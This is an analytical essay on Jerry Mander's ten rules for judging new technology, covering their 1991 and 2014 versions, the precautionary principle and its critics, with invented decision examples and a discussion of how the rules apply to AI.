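# Jerry Mander's Ten Rules for Judging New Technology

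## Jerry Mander and his ten rules

Jerry Mander (1936–2023) was an American advertising man who became a critic of modern technology. In his 1991 book *In the Absence of the Sacred*, about technology and the native peoples it affects, he gave ten rules for judging new inventions under the title "Ten Recommended Attitudes About Technology". He wanted people to presume a technology guilty until proven innocent, and to stop judging it by what it does for them personally. In 2014 he reworked the list into eight points.

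Before Mander told people to distrust promoters' claims, he wrote such claims for a living. In 1966 Howard Gossage, a San Francisco advertising executive, invited him to join his firm. The Nation's *Jerry Mander Was the Groundbreaking Activism-Adman* credits the two with an ad that helped stop the US government from building two dams that would have flooded the Grand Canyon. Their client was the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation whose membership doubled to nearly 80,000 between 1966 and 1968. Turner (2023), in *In Appreciation*, attributes that growth to Mander and the Internal Revenue Service, which revoked the club's tax exemption over one of his ads; the news won the club sympathy. Meanwhile, Mander kept writing ads for Land Rovers and audio equipment. Catherine Ingram, who interviewed him about the 1991 book for The Sun, describes his discomfort at selling consumption by day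 when he had come to see it as a root cause of the destruction he campaigned against at night. By 1972 the firm had stopped trying to do both, and Mander went on to form a nonprofit agency for public-interest advertising.

In *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978), Mander argued that nobody could reform television, whoever controlled it, because its faults lay in the medium itself. In the 1991 book he makes the same kind of argument about computers, space travel and genetic engineering. His 1993 article of the same title, *In the Absence of the Sacred*, describes how the book came about. He had planned two books, one a critique of technological society and the other a sequel of sorts to Dee Brown's *Bury My Heart at Wounded Knee*, a history of US violence against Native Americans. He merged them because he decided that neither subject made sense alone. In his view, technological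 societies need oil, uranium and land to keep growing, and they take them from native peoples.

Mander argues that the public first hears of an invention from the corporations that stand to profit, and from their allies in government and science. It therefore hears what he calls best-case scenarios, the optimistic accounts promoters use to introduce a product. Both Left and Right then accept the neutrality thesis, the view that a technology has no built-in social effects and that only its use is good or bad. As Talbott (1995) summarises the case in *On Being Responsible for Earth*, by the time people notice the damage, the technology is so intertwined with others that society can hardly remove it. Mander looked for an alternative in native societies, which were, in Publishers Weekly's (1991) summary, the only consistent opponents of technology. He had a good answer to critics who called this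 romantic, quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *In the Absence of the Sacred*: the romantics are the people who believe that technology will ever "live up to its own advertising".

### The list of 1991

The ten rules close chapter 3, "The Importance of the Negative View". Before presenting them, Mander discusses "holistic" criticism and the presumption of guilt, looks back at cars and telephones, and describes the victims of technology. He used "holistic" to mean judging a machine from many sides at once. The sample questions in the 1993 article are who gains and who loses, how the machine affects health, how it interlocks with existing technologies, and what people lose by adopting it.

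Several of the rules also answer chapter 2, where Mander describes a "Pro-Technology Paradigm", the habits of mind that he thinks make people welcome new technology. A reader's notes on the book, *Jerry Mander, In the Absence of the Sacred (1991)* (2010), list five of these habits, and a rule closely matches four of them: people hear mostly best-case scenarios (rule 1), no longer notice technology because it is everywhere, see how a tool helps them but miss its wider effects (rule 5), fall for the inherent appeal of machines (rule 4), and assume that technology is neutral (rule 3).

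In paraphrase, the ten rules are these:

1. Most of what people hear about a new technology comes from its promoters, so be "deeply skeptical of all claims".
2. Assume that any technology is guilty until someone proves it innocent.
3. Reject the neutrality thesis. Every technology has social, political and environmental consequences of its own, and people can identify them.
4. Give no weight to a technology's "natural flash and appeal". Its bad features take time to show.
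5. Never judge a technology by what it does for you. Look at all its effects, and ask who benefits most and to what end.
6. Treat each technology as one piece of a larger web, "megatechnology", and ask how the piece fits the web.
7. Distinguish technologies that mainly serve individuals or small communities, such as solar energy, from those too large for a community to control, such as nuclear energy. The large ones are the main problem of the day.
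8. If someone argues that the benefits of technological life outweigh the harm, recall that the American historian Lewis Mumford called such benefits "bribery". Cite the figures on crime, suicide, alienation and drug abuse, and on damage to the environment and to culture.
9. Do not accept that the genie cannot go back into the bottle, or that nobody can refuse a technology. People who believe this become passive.
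10. While the surrounding culture worships technology, emphasise the negative, because this restores balance.

Megatechnology is the only coined word in the list. In the interview *Jerry Mander* (London, 2001), Mander said he meant "a new reality where many technologies intertwine to create new technologies". He said people talk about the computer as if it were a single machine, when it depends on a great many others, so nobody can deal with it one to one any more. In the 1993 article, he describes the end point as a single worldwide web, political as well as technical. The word therefore refers to the whole system, so a very big machine on its own would not count.

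Copies of the list that circulate online differ in their wording of Rule 7, and the difference reverses its meaning. In GBurch1 (2000), in *SOC*, a mailing-list post whose sender had filed the rules under "anti-tech propaganda", the suspect technologies operate on a scale "outside of community control". Overgrown Path's *Assume all technology guilty until proven innocent* has the same words, but in PHOTO/arts Magazine's *Nothing Is Sacred* they operate "on a scale of community control", with nuclear energy as the example. This last version cannot be right, because the rule contrasts two kinds of technology and this wording would put both under community control. Mander also told London that nuclear power requires centralised military and industrial institutions, whereas a community can run solar power without connecting to the grid. A copyist almost certainly dropped the word "outside".

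### The list of 2014

In October 2014 the International Forum on Globalization, a think tank Mander had founded, held a two-day teach-in in New York called "Techno-Utopianism and the Fate of the Earth". Mander gave the opening remarks and ended them with a list of eight attitudes, most of which come directly from the ten rules.

| 2014 point | 1991 rule | What Mander changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Precautionary principle | 1 and 2 | Merges the two, gives them a name, and demands legal force |
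| 2. Personal benefit | 5 | Adds "with what consequences" to the question of who benefits most |
| 3. Neutrality | 3 | Adds cultural consequences, the car as an example, and the complaint that the neutrality thesis puts all blame on users |
| 4. Megatechnology | 6 | Turns to what lies behind a device, such as the mining of lithium for phone batteries |
| 5. Scale | 7 | Leaves out the individual user and adds an instruction: always favour the small-scale technology |
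| 6. The genie | 9 | Replaces the warning about passivity with a remedy, public discussion |
| 7. Negativity | 10 | Almost nothing |
| 8. Economic system | None | New: asks whether capitalism is still viable, given its need for constant growth on a finite planet |

Mander dropped rule 4, on flash and appeal, and rule 8, on bribery, without explaining why, and both seem like real losses. He was still thinking about the appeal of machines, since earlier in the talk he recalled visiting the New York World's Fair as a small boy in 1940 and being thrilled by its corporate visions of the future. But rule 4 also contained the list's only statement that harms emerge slowly, which is a large part of the case for suspecting a technology before any harm has appeared. Without rule 8, the list does not directly answer anyone who admits the harms but thinks the benefits are worth having anyway.

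The new eighth point exists in two versions. In the talk, Mander named capitalism, which he had criticized two years earlier in his book *The Capitalism Papers*. Katie Singer later republished the list with his widow's permission, and her version refers instead to "any system" with an intrinsic need for constant growth. Her broader wording is arguably closer to Mander's view in 1993, when he complained that capitalists and Marxists shared a faith in technological progress.

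The purpose of the list had also changed. In 1991 Mander recommended the rules as attitudes for readers to keep in mind. In 2014 he asked his audience to agitate for them and to "get them codified". He singled out the presumption of guilt: "That's the precautionary principle. It must be codified."

### The precautionary principle

The name connects rule 2 with a large body of law and philosophy. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before it is scientifically certain. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel traces its spread from the 1980s onward through international environmental agreements on subjects from chlorofluorocarbons to climate change. Part of the motive was regret over past failures to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the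 example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

One of the most quoted versions is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted seven months after Mander's book appeared. It states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty ..." cost-effective action to prevent environmental degradation.

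This is a weak form of the principle, little more than the rule that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. A government can restrict a chemical without conclusive evidence of harm, but the manufacturer does not have to show that the chemical is safe.

On Steel's definition, strong forms of the precautionary principle require precaution against any serious environmental hazard that is scientifically plausible. Many also shift the burden of proof, and the side that bears it must supply the evidence or lose the case. The standard example is the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998. It places the burden on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". A chemical manufacturer, for example, must first show that its product is safe, and may not sell it if there is no evidence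 either way.

This requires the proponent to prove safety up to some threshold, just as critics now have to prove harm up to some threshold before a government will ban anything. Opponents often take it as a demand for proof of absolute safety, which nobody could supply, and conclude that it would halt all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a misconception. Where the threshold lies and what kind of evidence counts towards it are still open questions.

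Rule 2 is a strong form of the precautionary principle, and it is more sweeping than the Wingspread Statement's version. The Wingspread Statement calls for precaution when an activity "raises threats of harm", and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration sets a higher threshold. Mander treats every technology as suspect, even before anyone has named a harm it might do. He was therefore too quick in 2014 to equate the presumption of guilt with the precautionary principle as a whole, since a reader could accept Principle 15 and still reject rule 2.

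Critics attack the weak and strong forms of the principle on opposite grounds, which Steel calls the dilemma objection. They say that weak forms are true but trivial, since no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong forms contradict themselves, since precautions have risks of their own. Steel discusses the case of surgeons who give patients antibiotics to prevent infection. Heavy use of antibiotics also breeds resistant bacteria, so a strong principle appears both to require the prescription and to forbid it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, concludes that the principle in its strongest forms "leads in no direction at all". Steel thinks defenders can escape the dilemma through proportionality, which means fitting the precaution to the size of the risk, though he grants that earlier writers left the idea too vague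 to answer the objection.

Rule 2 as Mander wrote it is hard to reconcile with proportionality, because he applies the same presumption to every technology, whatever the size of the danger. Neither of his lists contains a standard of proof, so a legislature that codified the rule, as he urged, would have to write one.

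## Rules on claims and proof

Rules 1, 2, 4 and 10 concern whom to believe about a new technology and what to assume until better evidence arrives. Though scattered through the list, they form one procedure. Mander wrote in 1993 that none of a technology's promoters is "motivated to report the negative sides" of it, so the audience should discount what they say (rule 1). Waiting for the other side of the story does not help much, because a technology's attractions are obvious on the first day and its harms appear years later (rule 4), when people may already depend on it. Early evidence therefore leans towards approval. To correct for this, Mander tells people to presume a technology harmful until it is shown not to be (rule 2) and to dwell on the negative (rule 10).

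Honesty from promoters would remove only the first of these biases, because even an inventor who disclosed everything could not yet know about an illness that takes twenty years to develop.

Someone applying the rules might also correct for the same bias several times. They might discount a company's safety study because the company paid for it, then presume guilt because companies hide things, then stress the negative because advertising is one-sided. That uses roughly one fact three times. Rule 10 avoids this problem if it is advice about public argument and the other rules are advice about what to believe. Mander told The Sun that the trick is to work out worst-case scenarios, broadcast them and start a general debate, after which society should have the political power to refuse. One-sided criticism can be acceptable in such a debate if the other side is also heard, and companies can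 make their case through advertising.

### The car and nuclear power

Mander's main example in The Sun is the car. Promoters promised freedom and private, noiseless, comfortable travel, and nobody debated whether to adopt it. If they had, he thought, people would have asked whether they wanted to pave the landscape, move into concrete cities and let one resource, oil, dominate world politics. He traced the Gulf War of 1991 to the adoption of the car a hundred years earlier.

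Mander treats nuclear power as an exception because the public saw its worst case before the sales campaign began. People first heard of it when the bomb killed, by his figure, eighty thousand people in Hiroshima, so anyone who promised clean, unlimited energy had to overcome an existing fear.

As a trial of Mander's procedure, this had mixed results. People did eventually argue about nuclear power on a large scale, and his interviewer, Catherine Ingram, thought the argument had crippled the industry. But the industry survived, and Mander noted a movement to expand it. People who hear the worst case first can also argue about the wrong harm. In 2001 Mander complained to London about waste that stays dangerous for 250,000 years, a problem nobody had learned about from Hiroshima.

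Mander also told The Sun that American society had "no mechanism" for hearing the downside of a technology. This was an exaggeration. *Choosing Our Technological Futures* (Anderson, 2025) describes how Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the potential effects of new technologies. The office was still operating when Mander's book came out, but it could only advise, and a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995.

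### What inventors know

When Mander listed the effects of the car, Ingram asked who could have foreseen them. Mander answered that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had examined what people said about technologies at the time of their invention. According to him, they found that inventors and sellers already know most of the effects. He thought this was logical because companies spend a lot of money working out every possible use of a product and discover the harms along the way. He said they then play down those harms.

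He did not name the study. It was probably the work on the telephone by Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed MIT's research programme on communications policy, since Mander looks back at the telephone in the same chapter as the ten rules. MIT's seminars for the telephone's centenary in 1976 led to an anthology, *The Social Impact of the Telephone*. Pool's own book, *Forecasting the Telephone*, followed in 1983. A post on ibiblio, an online library, describes it as a study of what experts and others said the telephone would do to people's lives. Its subtitle includes the phrase "retrospective technology assessment". Anderson explains that in this method researchers take a technology whose history they know, go back to its early years, and ask whether an assessment based only on the information available then would have helped anyone to avoid the harms.

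The telephone's history supports Mander only in part. Alexander Graham Bell, its inventor, roughly foresaw the network that people went on to build. In an 1878 letter to the organisers of a telephone company, he imagined wires linking houses, shops and factories through a central office. Others close to the business misjudged the invention. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, an essay that draws on the MIT anthology, reports that the president of the telegraph company Western Union turned down an offer of Bell's patents for $100,000 in 1876 and called the telephone an electrical toy. Elisha Gray, who came within hours of beating Bell to the Patent Office, had written in 1875 that it had "no commercial value at present". Many people expected the telephone to be used for broadcasting. In Hungary, an entrepreneur started a service in 1893 that sent news, concerts and lectures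 down the line, and it gained more than six thousand subscribers.

These people misjudged the telephone's uses, whereas Mander's claim also covers its harms. Historians and social scientists made very few important forecasts of its social effects. Some journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but its developers and experts on law enforcement did not. This fits poorly with rule 1, because here a best-case scenario came from people with nothing to sell. Pool judged this record leniently. American Heritage quotes his remark that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction".

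If this is the right study, it covers one technology, and its best evidence for Mander is that one inventor foresaw his machine's main use. The general claim that makers know most of a technology's effects goes well beyond that evidence.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with rule 4, because harms that makers know from the start shouldn't be "slow to emerge". Mander's best answer is that they emerge slowly for the public, because companies keep quiet. That explains the harms companies hide, but some harms surprise everyone. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Gremlin in the Machine* reviews a book by Edward Tenner, a former science editor, who calls such surprises "revenge effects" and thinks nearly every technological development has them. Other harms depend on decisions that nobody has yet made. Mander told London that car and oil companies conspired in the 1930s to destroy public transport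 in Los Angeles. Historians dispute how much that mattered, but even on Mander's account nobody could have discovered this harm by studying a car in 1900.

Rule 2 does not depend on the MIT claim, however. The burden of proof gives makers a reason to disclose their evidence of harms they know about and to look for harms they don't. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, counts this among the benefits of strong precaution, since firms then know they must research the risks of their products. The usual arrangement rewards companies for not looking. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that legislators and officials often want evidence of harm before they act, and a company that runs no studies provides no such evidence.

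### Testing for harms that come late

Rule 4 creates a harder problem for rule 2. If harms take years to appear, no test before release could prove a technology innocent, so presuming it guilty would amount to banning it.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the test. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a new system. Approving a harmless system brings a benefit of 10, approving a harmful one brings a loss of 100, and refusing brings nothing either way. If p is the chance that the system is harmful, approval pays on average when

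10 × (1 − p) > 100 × p

which means that p must be below 10/110, or about 9%. The regulator starts at 20%, so without more evidence the answer is no.

Now the maker gives the system a test that harmless systems pass 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 800 are harmless, and 760 of those pass. The decision depends on how many of the 200 harmful ones also pass.

| Harmful systems that pass | Number out of 200 | Chance of harm after a pass | Decision |
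|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 20% | Refuse |
| 40% | 80 | 9.5% | Refuse |
| 20% | 40 | 5% | Approve |

The top row is the case that rule 4 describes. If a harm takes ten years to show and the test lasts six months, harmful systems pass as often as harmless ones, and a pass gives the regulator no reason to be less suspicious. If 40% of harmful systems pass, the test catches most of them but still falls just short of changing the decision. Passing more of the harmless systems would barely help. Even if all 800 of them passed, 80 of the 880 successful systems would be harmful, which is exactly the break-even point of one in eleven. To change the decision, the tester has to catch more of the harmful systems. A company therefore tells the public very little by announcing that its product "passed safety testing", unless it also says how often a dangerous product would have passed.

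The starting figure matters just as much. Someone who started at 5% would approve the system without any test. Mander's presumption of guilt amounts to a high starting figure, but he gives no method for setting it.

The regulator can err by refusing a harmless system, a false alarm that loses 10 in benefits here, or by approving a harmful one, a miss that does 100 in harm. Criminal courts presume innocence because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. Mander reverses the presumption for machines because he thinks approving a harmful one is worse than refusing a harmless one, and with these figures he is right. He might well be wrong about a vaccine during an epidemic, since a needless delay could kill more people than a rare side effect would.

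The best answer to slow harms is provisional approval, in which the regulator lets a limited group use the system, watches what happens, and keeps the power to withdraw it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trial on a tenth of the eventual users reveals every harmful system before wider release. A harmless system still brings its full benefit of 10 eventually, while a harmful one does 10 units of harm instead of 100. With a 20% chance of harm, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This is better than refusal, which gives 0, and immediate full approval, which gives an average loss of 12.

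A good trial also needs people looking for social effects as well as technical faults. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, propose that social scientists and policy researchers work alongside the engineers from the start.

Provisional approval fails if the harm appears only after the trial ends or spreads beyond the trial group, because then the loss goes back to 100. It also fails if nobody can withdraw the technology any more. Mander told Ingram that even people who think cars are inappropriate can hardly function without one. A trial has to end before its users become that dependent on the technology.

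### Sunstein's objection

Good tests do not remove the objection that strong precaution rules out every option. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing is also risky, so the principle forbids that too.

This problem especially affects rule 2, because Mander presumes all technology guilty until proven innocent, and a society that refuses a new machine usually keeps an old one. A city that refused cars in 1900 would have kept its horses, with their manure and accidents. If both are presumed guilty, rule 2 does not help anyone choose between them.

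One reply is to restrict the principle to serious or irreversible damage. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong version lacks this limit. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would invoke the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, the people proposing the action would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

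In the invented example, if the loss from a harmful system rises from 100 to 1,000, approval requires a chance of harm below about 1%, and even the best test in the table is no longer good enough. As the possible loss grows without limit, the acceptable chance of harm shrinks towards zero.

Taleb's limit removes most of the paralysis, since few technologies could cause ruin and society can usually survive without those that could. Some paralysis would remain if using a technology and refusing it both risked ruin, for example if a dangerous technology were also the only way to stop a deadly pandemic. Mander would also have to accept that the rule would probably no longer cover the car and television, whatever they have done to cities and families.

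Another reply would still allow ordinary technologies but would require comparing them with the alternatives. The Wingspread Statement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, calls for examining "the full range of alternatives, including no action". This seems the better way to fix rule 2. The maker would have to show that the new machine is probably better than what people would otherwise use, and a good machine can meet that standard.

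### Two assumptions that AI strains

Mander aimed rule 1 at promoters who hide the dangers of their products, but AI developers often publicise those dangers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Mander's scheme, AI therefore looks more like nuclear power than like the car, because the public heard about the worst case early. But the AI warning was a forecast by the people building the technology, whereas the public knew the dangers of nuclear technology from the bombing of Hiroshima.

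Some critics call such warnings another form of hype, because saying that a product could end humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Mander's wording of Rule 1 covers this possibility, since he recommended scepticism towards "all claims", which includes gloomy ones. But scepticism about a warning cannot simply mean disbelief, or people would relax whenever a developer admitted a danger, which is the opposite of what Mander wanted.

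A warning deserves more weight when the person giving it gives something up by doing so. A company loses very little by making a general remark about extinction, but it loses more by publishing its own model's failures or delaying a release because of them. The same goes for promises. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas blog post, says that many American AI companies assured the Biden administration in 2023 that they would follow precautionary guidance. It says those assurances have "largely melted away", especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a competing model in early 2025.

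A developer can also be frank about a distant catastrophe while saying little about an ordinary harm that is already happening. The 2014 list, in the version Singer published, includes a question that fits this case well: "What's been left out of the story?"

Mander wrote Rule 10 for a "climate of technological worship", so it depends on the public mood, which changes. Anderson recalls that vaccines and the space race thrilled Americans in the 1960s, but that a more cautious attitude also emerged in those years, which some scholars trace to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides. Polls in 2026 show that the public is wary of AI. By Mander's reasoning, more negativity about AI might therefore upset the balance instead of restoring it.

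His defenders could answer that public mood is the wrong measure. Anderson sees no significant public debate about the social, economic or environmental effects of AI, and thinks Americans mostly leave such choices to the market. People can worry about a technology and still have no say in whether society adopts it. If that is true of AI, emphasising the negative will do little, because the public already has doubts but no way to act on them.

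## Rules on effects: who benefits, at what scale, in what system

In rules 3, 5, 6 and 7, Mander tells sceptics which effects to look for. He asks them to look beyond their own use of a machine to the power it gives others and the system it needs. In rules 8 and 9, he replies to people who admit the harm but think the benefits are worth it, or that it is too late to refuse the technology.

### Whether technologies are neutral

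Mander's case against the idea that technology is neutral rests largely on television. He recalls how activists in the 1960s competed for twenty seconds on the network news, believing that anyone who got access to television could use it for their own ends. He thinks they were bound to lose, because television was so expensive, reached so far and shaped opinion so well that corporations, the government and the military would inevitably control it. At conferences he kept hearing that "Machines don't cause problems, people do", and he thought this belief suited the people who profit from the machines.

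Mander's argument shows that television suits large institutions, but not that it must belong to them. Countries with public broadcasters have kept advertisers off some channels, although even there a few people speak to millions.

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argues that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power, while others are only "strongly compatible" with one. To illustrate the stronger claim, he quotes Mander, who wrote in his 1978 book that anyone who accepts nuclear power plants also accepts "a techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run them. Winner's own clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state that owns one, democratic or not, needs a rigid chain of command. Solar energy illustrates the weaker claim. Its advocates say it suits democracy because local people can understand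 and control it, but they do not say it requires democracy.

Even if a technology requires a certain kind of authority, that requirement may apply only to the people who operate it. A ship at sea may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but the country that owns the ship does not need to be governed that way. Winner fears that nuclear power would affect the wider society. If reactors ran on recycled plutonium, the danger of theft could lead governments to spy on workers and ordinary citizens.

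Other technologies leave more room for choice. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by about $5 to $7 a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had plotted this. A similar machine, designed or introduced differently, could have had other effects.

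| Link between technology and power | Example | What a society can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| One design favours some people | Tomato harvester | The design and who can afford it |
| Strongly compatible | Solar energy and local democracy | The institutions around it |
| Required | Atom bomb and a rigid chain of command | Whether to have it at all |

Ian Barbour, a physicist and theologian, puts more weight on social context. In The Gifford Lectures' *Views of Technology*, he says that technologies are "seldom neutral" because people build their purposes into the design, but that most designs leave some choice about use. He notes that inventors in the late nineteenth century built many types of bicycle for different riders, and that the engineering did not dictate which type would win. Barbour also cites a survey of journal articles, which found that scholars who trace broad trends often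 conclude that technology determines history, while those who study one machine in detail usually find competing interests behind its design. This finding should worry Mander's readers, because he generalizes very broadly.

Barbour and Mander both reject the thesis that technology is neutral, but they disagree about whether its effects are "inherent", as Mander puts it in rule 3. Mander is right about the bomb, and Barbour is probably right about the harvester. Before refusing a machine under rule 3, people should check whether a new design or a different owner would remove the harm. In Singer's copy of the 2014 list, Mander credits Winner with the idea behind the rule, but in 1986 Winner held that only some technologies leave no such choice of design or ownership.

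### Computers and relative power

Mander's main example for rule 5 is the computer. He accepts that it helps individuals, who use it to edit their writing and join networks. But he thinks it helps armies, banks, governments and multinational corporations far more, because they can use it to move money and information around the world instantly. He thinks these institutions gain power relative to individuals, even though individuals feel more powerful.

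Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a neighbourhood group is fighting a company over a planning decision, and each side's influence depends on its share of their combined capacity to find information and reach people. Computers raise the group's capacity from 10 to 12 and the company's from 100 to 200.

| Who uses computers | Group | Company | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
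| Nobody | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| Both | 12 | 200 | 5.7% |
| Only the company | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |

The group can do 20% more than before and has still lost more than a third of its influence.

This depends on proportions, which Mander's question "who benefits most?" does not capture. If computers had raised the group from 10 to 20 and the company from 100 to 150, the company would have gained five times as much, yet the group's share would have risen from 9.1% to 11.8%. Mander needs evidence that large institutions gain proportionally more, but he mostly asserts that they do. Winner has slightly better support, reporting that studies of computers and social change usually show powerful groups adapting the machines to keep control. This is a weaker claim than Mander's, and Winner adds that a society could change the trend through deliberate effort.

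Also, relative power matters only where people compete. If a computer helps a doctor find the right drug, the patient loses nothing when a bank gets a faster computer.

In The Sun, Catherine Ingram asked Mander why environmentalists should give up computers if they get some benefit from them, since a little help is better than none. Mander answered that he did not tell campaigners to stop using television. He thought there should be no television at all, and that the same could be said of computers.

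In the table, once the company has computers, the group does better with them (5.7%) than without them (4.8%), as Ingram said, but it would do best if nobody had them (9.1%), as Mander said. Mander did not use a computer himself, which on these figures is a small sacrifice that changes nothing. His argument matters in practice only if a whole society can refuse a technology, so rule 5 depends heavily on rule 9.

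Ingram raised a harder case, that of a woman who had conceived a child to provide bone marrow for an older daughter with leukaemia. Ingram also asked whether people should refuse a genetically engineered cure for AIDS. Mander conceded that "one would do anything to save one's kid", but said that he wanted a way of life in which such questions did not come up. That is a poor answer to someone whose child is ill. Rule 5 does not require it either, since the patient arguably benefits most from a cure for a fatal disease. Singer, who loves the rule, doubts that she can or should leave her own benefit out entirely. She seems right, because benefits to individuals are a large part of what a technology does for society.

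### The system behind the device

Rule 6 can change the verdict on a machine that looks good on its own. Barbour describes how Western experts in the 1960s advised people in India and Bangladesh to use large drilling rigs and imported diesel pumps for their wells. By 1975 two thirds of the pumps had broken down because users lacked the skills and maintenance networks to keep them running. Mander usually had the opposite problem in mind, a device that works well because of a system that does damage elsewhere, such as the lithium mines that mobile phones depend on.

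It is hard to decide how much of the surrounding system to include when judging a technology. Mander told Ingram that nobody could remove television and leave everything else in place, so discussing television meant discussing all of technology. A government that took this literally could never decide anything. But if it counted only what a new device adds to the existing system, one more car would always look harmless, because the roads are already there. A better approach is to estimate how many people will adopt the device and judge the system they would need together.

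Rule 7 has roots in Mumford's work. *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964) divides technology into two traditions. "Democratic" technics are small in scale and stay under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when they include machines. "Authoritarian" technics began with the kings of the fourth millennium BC, who organised thousands of labourers into what Mumford considered a human machine. Mander illustrates the rule with solar and nuclear energy.

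Singer objects that even a solar panel on one family's roof depends on mining, smelting, chemicals, water and intercontinental shipping. The family also needs batteries or a grid connection. If people count manufacture and disposal, she suggests, perhaps no technology is "small" or "local". She uses rule 6 against rule 7, and if she is right, Mander can no longer separate solar energy from nuclear.

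The best reply is that rule 7 concerns control, which comes in degrees. One measure of control is how long a community could keep a technology running if its suppliers stopped cooperating. A solar panel will produce electricity for decades after its maker goes bankrupt, though the electronics attached to it may fail sooner. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, needs specialists every day.

This preserves the distinction, but the distinction then applies more to how devices are controlled than to the devices themselves. An energy company can put the same panels in a field and control them as tightly as it controls a coal plant. Winner wrote that the social effects of renewable energy would depend on the institutions that deliver it as well as on the hardware. People who live near the mine also gain no control when a distant household becomes independent. Mander's instruction in 2014 always to favour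 the small scale is therefore too strong. A village diesel generator is under local control, but it pollutes far more per unit of electricity than a distant wind farm does.

### Mumford's bribe

In rule 8, as An Overgrown Path gives it, Mander says that Mumford called the "alleged benefits" of technological life bribery. But Mumford thought the benefits were real. In the 1964 essay he lists food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education, and says he "would not belittle, still less deny" what technology has produced. He calls the bargain a "magnificent bribe" because people can have all these goods only if they ask for nothing that the system does not provide and take everything it does provide in the quantities it requires.

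This is a better argument than Mander's short version. Saying that the benefits outweigh the harms assumes that people can weigh them and then choose. Mumford worries that accepting the goods gradually removes the choice. Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, argues that the bribe has been turning into blackmail since the spread of digital technology. Mander had made a similar point to Ingram about cars and telephones. But the argument does not show that the harms are greater than the benefits. Mumford himself wanted to keep the benefits while cutting the system back far enough to leave people alternatives, for example by redesigning cities for walkers.

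Mander's other advice in rule 8, to cite figures on crime, suicide and drug abuse, is much weaker. These problems have many causes, and their rates do not move together. Violent crime in the United States peaked around 1991, the year of Mander's book, and had fallen by roughly half by 2014, while the internet and mobile phones spread. The suicide rate fell in the 1990s and rose after 2000. Anyone who blames technology for both crime and suicide has to explain why the two trends diverged. Mander's comparison with native societies does not establish that technology is to blame either. He told Ingram about some Penan people, on trial for blocking a logging bridge, who could think of no crime in their society except failing to share. That is one anecdote, and the Penan differ from Americans in many ways besides technology.

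Narrower claims about a technology's harms can succeed. British households once cooked with coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and many people used it for suicide. As suppliers removed the carbon monoxide in the 1960s and 1970s, suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third. Coal gas had contributed to those deaths, and suppliers fixed the problem without households having to give up gas cookers.

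### Putting the genie back

Rule 9 claims that a society can refuse a technology, even after it has spread, and that people who think refusal is impossible become passive. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, so evidence of passivity does not show that a society can give up a technology once it has spread.

Barbour supports the claim about passivity. He calls unrelieved pessimism a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who are convinced they can do nothing will do nothing. But his criticism is directed at critics of technology, and it applies to Mander too. In a passage from his 1991 book, quoted by Talbott, Mander writes that technological evolution leads inevitably to its next stages, which "can be altered only slightly". A reader who believed that would have little reason to follow rule 9.

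In June 2023, the American environmental writer Richard Heinberg wrote in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, that AI was already far along its learning curve and "The genie is out of the bottle." He discussed a proposal to stop all AI development through an emergency international agreement but did not endorse it, and ended by calling for collective wisdom. In Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2024), first published nine months later, he called for a total ban under a global treaty and described his earlier article as "quaintly outdated".

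This fits Mander's claim about passivity, since Heinberg asked for less while he thought it was too late to stop AI. But he said he changed his position because new dangers had appeared. His readers fit the claim better. One could not dispute anything he said, but feared it was too late to stop AI. Others predicted that rival countries would build it anyway, and they may have been right.

Heinberg offers three precedents for refusing a technology, and concedes that banning AI would probably be harder than any of them. In one, he says, Chinese leaders shut down an early coal-based industry about a thousand years ago. This is a doubtful example of deliberate refusal, because wars and invasions also disrupted that industry.

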